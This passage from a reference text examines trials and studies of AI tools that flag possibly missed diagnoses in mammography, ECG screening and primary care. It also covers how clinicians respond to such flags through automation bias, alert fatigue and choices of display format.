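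Interval cancers could give a better estimate of what the alert adds. The program also scored the control group's mammograms without showing the results, and 3,140 were above the cut-off for an alert. Radiologists will have recalled some of these women anyway, but interval cancers among the others would show what the alert could have caught. After two to three years of follow-up, Eisemann and colleagues also plan to study the 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and rejected, which would show how often the radiologists were right.

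### MASAI: fewer readings for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids the problem of radiologists' choices by assigning women at random. The trial, described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For half of them, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could use the program's results as they read. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without the program.

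According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, and the program cut radiologists' readings by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add two years of follow-up. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the program, but that difference could be due to chance.

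Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. Finding more cancers at screening raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. The published figures imply interval cancer rates of about 1.6 per 1,000 with the program and 1.8 without it. If the rate had stayed at 1.8 while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

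Screening with the program found about six extra cancers for each interval cancer it may have prevented. The other five may be cancers that the next screen would have found, cancers that would have appeared later still, or overdiagnosis. The European position paper treats the small, invasive tumours without spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. But a small invasive tumour can also be one that would never have caused symptoms, so tumour type alone can't show whether finding these cancers helped patients.

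AusDoc reports 27% fewer interval cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive, and 21% fewer large tumours. If the system mainly prevents dangerous interval cancers, it could do more good than the overall fall of 12% suggests.

In MASAI, the program changed how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they could see while reading. The trial did not test a flag on negative results, so it can't show how many cancers a flag would have found after an ordinary negative reading. It does show that most mammograms could have one human reading instead of two without interval cancers rising enough to cancel the gain in detection.

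### If nobody reads the low-risk mammograms

A programme could go further and let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with the PRAIM data by treating every mammogram tagged "normal" as negative. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer mammograms. Adjusted cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group.

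The loss is small because radiologists found few cancers among the tagged mammograms. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. But these 20 are only the cancers that a radiologist could see, so the simulation leaves out any tumour that both the program and the radiologists missed.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where radiologists read without the program. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers) and the groups had different radiologists. If the tag did have this effect, careful human reading of these mammograms would find more cancers than the AI group's figures suggest.

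A programme that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would need another way to find the cancers it missed. Having radiologists read a random sample would be inefficient. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged mammograms, so reading a random 10,000 would find about 2. Giving a random sample of women MRI scans would also find tumours that mammograms don't show, but it would cost far more.

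Using the registry is a more practical check. A programme could link every interval cancer to the score of the woman's last mammogram and report the interval cancer rate separately for women whose images nobody read. This would cover everyone without extra tests, but the results would take two or three years. In PRAIM, Vara updated the underlying models three times in less than two years, so the results might describe software no longer in use.

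### How AISmartDensity selects women for MRI

A second reading can't find a tumour that the mammogram doesn't show. AISmartDensity was designed to select women for MRI instead, so it estimates more than visible signs of cancer.

To score the visible signs, the developers combined their own network with Insight MMG, a commercial program from Lunit. The other two components score underlying risk and masking, meaning how easily breast tissue could hide a tumour. A woman can have a high total because her tissue is hard to read and her underlying risk is high, even if nothing in her mammogram looks like cancer.

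The cut-off is a percentile, not a probability of cancer, so it doesn't show whether a scan is worthwhile for a woman just above it. The trial's average yield doesn't show this either, because cancer was probably more common among women with the highest scores.

The share of women selected differs between reports. Salim and colleagues counted 4,103 women with high scores out of 59,354, or 6.9%. According to Gudmundsson, the final report counts 4,555 out of 59,810, or 7.6%. The later total has 456 more women, and 452 more with high scores. The researchers probably added back a group they had left out of the first count, nearly all of whom had high scores, since a lower cut-off would not have increased the total. Both reports include the same 1,315 women in the randomised trial, so the change affects the share selected but not the comparison between the trial's groups.

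The score often disagrees with breast density, the usual basis for offering extra imaging.

| Breast density | Women scored | Women with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fatty | 6,927 | 8 (0.1%) |
| Scattered dense tissue | 19,170 | 358 (1.9%) |
| Heterogeneously dense | 27,742 | 3,055 (11%) |
| Extremely dense | 5,515 | 682 (12%) |

Only 17% of the women selected had extremely dense breasts, and the program left out 88% of all women with extremely dense breasts. A screening programme that offered MRI only to women with extremely dense breasts would have scanned a largely different group.

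### What the MRI scans found

The hospital randomly assigned 663 of the 1,315 participants to a single MRI scan and 652 to ordinary screening. Of the 663, 559 had the scan, and 36 of those had cancer, or 64 per 1,000 scans (95% interval 47 to 88).

The scans also caused false alarms. Doctors biopsied 71 women and found no cancer in 35 of them, about one benign biopsy for every cancer found. This ratio excludes the 24 women who had a suspicious scan but no biopsy.

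Most of the cancers were worth finding, judging by their type, since only 5 of the 35 that surgeons had removed were purely in situ. The invasive tumours had a median size of 13 mm. Salim and colleagues cite average sizes of 15.8 mm for cancers found by mammography screening in the Stockholm area and 19.6 mm for interval cancers. But most of the tumours were hormone-sensitive and of intermediate grade, so the interim results could not show how many would soon have become interval cancers.

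In the final results, published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026, late detection (an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes) occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women in the control group and 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group over 27 months. According to Hall, interval cancers account for 19.4 of the 21.3 late detections prevented per 1,000 women, so a different size limit would change the result very little.

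With groups of this size, those rates correspond to about 17 women in the control group and 3 in the MRI group. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction, calculated from those approximate counts, is about 40% to 95%. In absolute terms, MRI prevented between 8 and 35 late detections per 1,000 women, with a best estimate of one for every 40 scans.

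The definition of late detection may also make MRI look more effective than it was. About a quarter of the tumours that surgeons removed after an MRI diagnosis measured 17 mm or more, and three women had cancer in their lymph nodes. If all of these had counted as late, the rate in the MRI group would have been well above 4.8 per 1,000, so the final analysis appears to exclude cancers that the extra scan found. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to count what screening missed, since the scan probably found them sooner than ordinary care would have. But counting just the three women with affected lymph nodes would roughly double the MRI group's rate, to about 9 per 1,000.

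MRI found 36 cancers, but the number of late detections fell by about 14. Some of the other 22 or so would probably have been found at the next mammogram while still small. Others might have appeared after the 27 months or not at all.

### How many late cancers the score captures

The Stockholm researchers also followed women with low scores, which most evaluations of flags don't do. Gudmundsson reports that just under 3 per 1,000 of them had a late detection, about a ninth of the rate in the control group. The low-scoring women were not part of the randomised comparison, but their outcomes can be used to estimate the flag's sensitivity.

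If the low-score figure applies to all 55,255 women who were not flagged, they would have had about 160 late detections. Without MRI, the 4,555 flagged women would have had about 119 at the control group's rate. Flagging 7.6% of women would therefore capture about 43% of all late detections. Because the control group had only about 17 events, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 54%. The estimate also assumes that women who joined the trial had the same risk as those who declined.

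Researchers have tested other programs on interval cancers in a similar way. The British study of 524 interval cancers mentioned at the start of this reference used Mirai, a model that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. Larsen and colleagues report the figures for Transpara in Norway, and Kelly and colleagues report the figures for Google's program.

| Program | Time between screens | Share of women above the cut-off | Later cancers among them |
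|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, Britain | 3 years | 10% | 26% of interval cancers |
| Google, Britain | 3 years | About 6.5% | 25% of interval cancers |
| Transpara, Norway | 2 years | About 10% | 45% of interval cancers |
| AISmartDensity, Sweden | 2 years | 7.6% | About 43% of late detections |

The two Scandinavian results look much better, but part of the difference is probably due to the longer gap between British screens, which leaves more time for new tumours to start growing. The Swedish figure also includes large tumours found at the next screen. The table therefore can't show which program ranks women best. Researchers would have to run all four on the same mammograms to find out.

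Even a good ranking helps only women who accept the scan. If the hospital could offer MRI to all 4,555 flagged women, and they attended as often as the women assigned to MRI in the trial, the scans might prevent about 97 of the 279 late detections (35%). But only 34% of invited women joined the trial. If the same share accepted MRI in ordinary care, the scans would prevent about 33 late detections (12%).

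### Selecting by score or by breast density

The closest comparison is DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a negative mammogram.

| | DENSE | ScreenTrustMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | Extremely dense breasts | High AISmartDensity score |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 16.5 | 64.4 |
| Share of women recalled after MRI who had cancer | 17.4% | 37.9% |
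| Interval cancers prevented per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 19.4 |

In DENSE, interval cancers fell by half among women invited to have MRI and by more than 80% among those who had it. Late detections in Stockholm also fell by about 80% overall. MRI therefore seems to have worked about equally well for the women who attended in DENSE and in Stockholm. The larger absolute benefit in Stockholm comes mainly from choosing women who were more likely to have a cancer that mammography would miss.

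The higher yield also lowers the cost of each cancer found. If an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram, as Salim and colleagues assume, finding one cancer costs as much as about 155 mammograms with their score, compared with about 600 with DENSE's method and about 200 in ordinary Swedish screening. These figures exclude the biopsies and treatment that follow. Preventing one late detection would cost as much as about 400 mammograms.

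These comparisons are between two trials that took place in different countries and recruited different age groups in different ways. In DENSE, the researchers compared women who were invited with women who were not, whereas everyone in ScreenTrustMRI had already agreed to take part. The DENSE figure of 4.1 probably refers to women who had the scan, and would be lower for everyone invited.

ScreenTrustMRI can't show whether score or density is the better way to select women for MRI, because only women with high scores were offered it. A direct comparison would require also offering MRI to some of the 4,833 women with extremely dense breasts and lower scores. Hospitals could reasonably replace density with the score if MRI found few cancers among these women, but might need to use both if it found many.

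The trial's radiologists also graded the amount of dense tissue on each MRI scan. They found cancer in 18 of 206 women with scattered dense tissue (9%), 13 of 288 with heterogeneously dense tissue (5%) and 5 of 59 with extremely dense tissue (8%). Among women with high scores, denser breasts did not make a hidden cancer clearly more likely, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

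MRI may not be the only suitable retest. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* describes a ten-site British trial in women with dense breasts and negative mammograms. The trial compares a short MRI scan, automated ultrasound and contrast-enhanced mammography with ordinary screening. If one of the other tests worked nearly as well as MRI, a hospital with few MRI scanners could act on more flags.

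### How far the Stockholm result goes

MedPath's *Image Analysis With Artificial Intelligence to Increase Precision in Breast Cancer Screening* lists a target of 2,500 participants for the trial, almost twice the number who joined. The result was still clear because late detection was so common in the selected group. MASAI had about 80 times as many participants but could not establish a fall in interval cancers, partly because these cancers occurred in fewer than 2 in 1,000 women.

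Each woman in the MRI group had only one scan. A first scan finds tumours that have built up over several years, so later rounds should find fewer, and the benefit per scan may fall. The hospital used only Hologic mammography machines, and the developers had trained the program only on Hologic images, so other hospitals would have to test it on their own machines before using it. The program is still a research tool without approval for clinical use, and Gudmundsson reports that its cost-effectiveness needs study.

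Finding more early cancers with MRI does not guarantee fewer advanced ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. The fall in late detections in ScreenTrustMRI is therefore much stronger evidence of benefit than the 64 cancers found per 1,000 scans, although it is not evidence of fewer deaths.

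Some of the cancers might have been found without MRI. Looking back, Salim and colleagues noticed faint suspicious signs on some of the negative mammograms. They plan to have radiologists re-read all the trial's mammograms to find out how many of the cancers a second reading could have caught. A second reading would probably miss many of the 16 cancers for which visible signs did not have the highest of the three scores. But if it caught even a third of the 36, a hospital could find those cancers in minutes and keep its MRI appointments for women whose mammograms still looked normal.

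## What clinicians do with a flag

A correct flag helps a patient only if a clinician sees and acts on it, and several later steps can still fail. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 negative results are wrong and a model flags 40 of those 100 patients. The other percentages in the table are assumptions.

| Step | Share of missed cases that pass it | Missed cases left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises a flag | 40% | 40 |
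| A clinician sees it | 90% | 36 |
| The clinician accepts it | 50% | 18 |
| The patient has the retest | 80% | 14 |
| The retest finds the disease | 80% | 12 |
| Treatment starts | 90% | 10 |

Only 10 of the 100 patients get treatment. Because the shares multiply, raising acceptance from 50% to 75% would help as much as raising the model's sensitivity from 40% to 60%. Either change would bring the number treated to about 16.

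The acceptance rate that matters is the one for patients who have the disease. If clinicians accept half of all flags at random, they accept half of the correct ones. If they can tell which flags are plausible, they might accept 80% of the correct ones while accepting half of all flags. A hospital that records only the overall acceptance rate can't tell these situations apart.

### EAGLE: a prompt to order a heart scan

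EAGLE was a randomised trial at 48 Mayo Clinic primary care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. A program checked patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm the condition with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart.

The program analyzed the ECGs of 22,641 patients, but only 165 of the 358 clinicians could see its results. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool are more likely to diagnose* reports that each result was either positive or negative, and that a positive one came with an email and the advice "to consider ordering an echocardiogram". Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not doing so got follow-up emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

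Clinicians with access to the reports newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for clinicians without access. That is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives an odds ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.61). The two groups ordered about the same number of echocardiograms, but clinicians with the reports ordered more of them for flagged patients.

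Clinicians varied widely in how they responded to flags. Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, divided the 165 clinicians by how often they ordered an echocardiogram after an alert. The 41 "high adopters" diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, and the 124 "low adopters" did so in 16.9%. Part of that gap is expected, because the diagnosis requires an echocardiogram and high adopters ordered more of them. But if the condition was equally common in both groups' patients, the low adopters left at least half of the cases undiagnosed.

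The low adopters may have had good reasons not to scan some patients. Their patients tended to be more complex, and a doctor may reasonably decide against scanning someone who already has several serious illnesses. The 41 high adopters are almost exactly a quarter of the 165 clinicians, so "high adopter" may simply mean the top quarter. If so, the number does not show how many clinicians took the alerts seriously.

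A later trial in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, covered 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients with AI results and 1.1% of those without. Echocardiogram rates were again similar, at 17.1% and 17.3%. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, explains that the inpatient alerts worked mainly by prompting doctors to consult a cardiologist, and that neither trial was designed to show whether patients benefited.

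### Electrocardiogram alerts and deaths in Taiwan

Another Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), did measure deaths. It involved 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. If a program classified a patient as at high risk of dying based on the ECG, the physician got a report and a warning message. The researchers randomised individual patients, so the same physicians treated both groups.

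Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The best estimate is about one fewer death per 140 patients, but the interval includes a benefit close to zero. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), who also got more intensive care in the alert group. Only high-risk ECGs triggered warnings, so one would expect both findings if the warnings caused the reduction.

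Cardiac deaths among the high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. This reduction of more than 90% is too large to accept without question, and the interval around it runs from 44% to 99%. The groups also shared physicians, which could have biased the result in either direction. Physicians may have learned from the alerts and watched their control patients more closely, which would hide some of the benefit. But if the absence of an alert reassured them, control patients may have had worse care than usual.

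In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin, one of the investigators, says that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most because doctors would already have given intensive care to those with clear critical symptoms. The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not establish how the alerts reduced deaths.

EAGLE's program looked for undiagnosed heart disease, and the Taiwanese trial's program looked for patients likely to die, whose serious illness doctors might not yet have recognised. Neither checked a formal negative result. A doctor may respond differently to a warning about a test they have already read as negative, because accepting it means admitting a possible mistake.

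### AI Consult: warnings about the clinician's own decisions

AI Consult, a system at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' own decisions for errors. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care. The model checks each key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, when the officer finishes it.

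The model returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is an advisory message that the officer can choose to open. Red means a safety-critical problem, and the officer has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. Penda's staff set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples, such as missing vital signs for a red alert, rather than by using a calibrated probability.

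*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the system's introduction across 15 clinics and almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access. For the rest, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared.

They measured how often officers acted by counting visits "left in red", where the model's last check of some part of the record was still red. At first, this share was 35–40% both for officers who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers, and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at 40% among the others. However, the officers who most often ignored alerts got worse again towards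 the end of the study.

Errors followed the same pattern. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access to AI Consult. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% less common and treatment errors 4% less common among clinicians with access, but both differences could be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, the reductions were 16% (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% (7% to 18%). The software had also improved, so coaching was not the only cause.

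The raters judged care from the written record, and officers with access wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. The raters also agreed only modestly on which records contained errors. At a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

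A system has to record whether anyone saw an alert, as one infant's death illustrates. The infant had vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and the model raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in those early weeks and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements.

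The colours were related to the error rate for diagnoses but not for the choice of diagnostic tests. Raters found errors in 46% of diagnoses left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, which is closest to a retest decision, the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

In a randomised trial that followed between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues compared patients of 52 officers who had AI Consult with patients of 51 officers who did not (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the system and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

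After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the share of patients who saw an officer with the system varied between clinics. It was 1,088 of 1,489 at one clinic and 90 of 675 at another. The adjusted estimate is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

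An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response to the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the system, whereas the earlier study relied on coaching, so the trial's results are closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software alone.

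Officers with the system again wrote better records, and their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high. But neither correct antibiotic use nor new diagnoses of high blood pressure improved, so better records are weak evidence that patients are healthier.

### Accepting a wrong flag, and relaxing when none appears

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It can lead a clinician to act on a wrong flag or to search less carefully because no flag has appeared. The second error is more dangerous for patients with a false negative.

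*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a useful program's would be, so the experiment shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but not how much harm they do in practice.

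In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI program's false marks on brain scans affected only some readers. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 with its false marks. Very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both times. With 30 readings per group, a small effect on experts could easily go unnoticed.

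In breast screening, the absence of a mark from an AI program can influence a radiologist as much as a mark does. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
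| Original screening of the same women | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Using the program, the radiologists avoided 71 false alarms but found 23 fewer cancers. After seeing its results, they changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. A third of the changes to normal were wrong.

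The researchers' explanation is that radiologists noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more suspicious. The program's cut-off suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so using it brought their performance back towards its ordinary level. The same could happen when a panel reads only flagged cases, because cancer is more common among them too. A second program with an ordinary screening cut-off might then reassure the panel too often. But every radiologist read without AI first, so practice or memory may account for part of the change.

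In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested more directly how readers are affected when the program marks nothing. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without the program, which failed to detect the cancers in 14 of them. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the program and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the program, 0.44 instead of 0.47. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to readers searching less when the program marked nothing.

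On 14 healthy mammograms with false marks, the readers' specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39%. They had already found these images suspicious without help, and may have dismissed the marks quickly. The researchers deliberately chose the 60 mammograms so that the program would be wrong on almost half of them, and these percentages therefore don't apply to everyday screening.

A program that is usually right can still improve decisions overall. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI support led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%. The average number of fractures each resident missed fell from 129 to 100.

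Clinicians can also trust a program too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the program's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the program was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Switching corrected 139 answers and made 82 wrong. Most clinicians in that study would probably have ignored a correct flag on a negative result.

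Even if flags appear only after the first reading, a clinician who knows that a program will check every negative may gradually become less careful, like the pathologist who left a suspicious spot for the program to resolve. A hospital could check for this by tracking how many cases the first reader finds before seeing any flags.

### What clinicians learn from false flags

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention, even to the important ones. Clinicians learn what to expect from flags largely from the yield, which is the share of flagged results that re-testing shows to be false negatives.

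| | 1 true miss per 20 flags | 1 true miss per 150 flags |
|---|---|---|
| True misses in a year | 26 | 3 or 4 |
| Chance that the first 20 flags are all false | 36% | 87% |
| Chance that the first 100 flags are all false | 0.6% | 51% |

If 1 flag in 20 is a real miss, the clinician sees one about every two weeks. If the rate is 1 in 150, about the yield in the Dutch chest X-ray study, half of clinicians would go through 100 flags without seeing a real miss. Those clinicians could reasonably predict from experience that the next flag is false and dismiss it, even if reviewing it is still worth the few seconds it takes.

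Clinicians can see a lower yield than the true one. If a clinician dismisses a correct flag and the patient goes elsewhere, the clinician counts the flag as a false alarm. When 1 in 20 flags is correct and a clinician dismisses half of the correct ones, the clinician will see only one confirmed miss per 40 flags. Reporting later diagnoses to clinicians would correct this impression.

Penda's experience suggests that thresholds and timing matter too. Early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts when the patient's history lacked details. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how officers recorded every visit, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Because of a design fault, acknowledging one alert also triggered another check before the officer had finished writing, which sometimes produced a string of unwanted pop-ups. Some officers still complained of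 alert fatigue in the final survey.

Frequent alerts do not always lead to fatigue. At the start of the study, about 45% of visits in the AI group had at least one red alert on the first check, and officers heeded more of them as the weeks went by. Many of those alerts pointed to real errors, unlike most flags on negative results. PRAIM's radiologists accepted about half of their alerts at a yield of 1 cancer in 11. None of these studies varied the yield, so they don't show at what yield clinicians stop responding.

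When few flags are true misses, a service can have one reviewer dismiss the obvious false flags first, as in the Dutch study. If the reviewer removes 140 of every 150 flags and keeps the one true miss, other clinicians see 1 true miss in every 10 flags. The reviewer may tire instead of the other clinicians, so the service should occasionally insert known misses to check that the reviewer still catches them.

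### A percentage, a colour or a mark on the image

Hospitals can show a flag in several ways, each with its own drawback.

| What the clinician sees | What it is good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage, such as 2% | Adding new information and comparing with the retest threshold | A low number may look negligible |
| A category, such as red or yellow | Deciding quickly what is urgent | It hides differences within a category, and green can look like a guarantee |
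| A marked region on the image | Rechecking one spot | It is no use if the image doesn't show the disease |
| A request to look again or order a test | Knowing what to do next | It does not show which of several flags is strongest |

Some displayed percentages are not probabilities. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a test in which people looking for signs of joint disease on X-rays saw the program's diagnosis, a numerical confidence score and a heat map. A reader could easily mistake the score for the probability that the diagnosis was correct.

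Displayed confidence changes clinicians' behaviour but does not necessarily improve their accuracy. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants assessed breast cancer cases with a program that was right about 80% of the time. When it showed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When it showed high confidence, their performance fell slightly.

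The clinician's own calibration may also matter. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses data on radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong can use the AI's advice just for those cases. But this association does not show that training clinicians to judge their own confidence would help.

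When a program's score appears can matter as much as its format. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, showed three radiologists breast ultrasound images and a program's rating of each in one of four categories, from "benign" to "malignant". When the radiologists saw the rating after recording their own opinion, their AUCs rose from 0.73–0.76 to 0.77–0.79, and none of the individual gains was statistically significant. When they saw it together with the image, their AUCs were 0.80–0.83. The program alone had an AUC of 0.86.

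The likely reason is that people defend an opinion they have already given. But the radiologists had seen the same cases at least four weeks earlier, which may have helped them in the second round. Several of the researchers also worked for the program's maker. If the effect is real, it is a problem for all flags on negative results, because they always come after somebody has decided. Sending the case to a different clinician would avoid asking the first one to reverse a decision.

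None of these studies compared the same flags with and without calibrated probabilities, so they don't show whether calibrated numbers improve clinicians' decisions. A number alone may not be enough, because most doctors in the tuberculosis studies described earlier wanted a probability of disease far above the calculated threshold before treating. A doctor who thinks similarly might dismiss a flag showing a 2% chance of disease, even if the threshold for retesting is 1.3%.

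A hospital could instead use the calibrated probability to decide whether to raise the flag, and show the clinician a recommendation with the number beside it. For example, the message could read that about 2% of similar patients have the disease and that the hospital advises a retest above 1.3%. The clinician would know what to do and could still update the figure if the patient mentioned a new symptom.

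A newer approach shows how reliable the program's reading is for each case. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on one such system, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. The system classifies each mammogram as reliably positive, reliably negative, or uncertain. For uncertain cases, it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

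| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly. A negative predictive value of 66% means cancer was very common among the study's mammograms. In ordinary screening, the figure would be above 99% even at the radiologists' unaided sensitivity. The results therefore don't show how the zones would perform where cancer is rare, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

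The uncertain zone could reduce one form of automation bias, because clinicians could tell an unmarked mammogram from one the program had confidently cleared. But they might be more likely to miss a cancer that the program wrongly placed in the reliably negative zone than one it had left unmarked.
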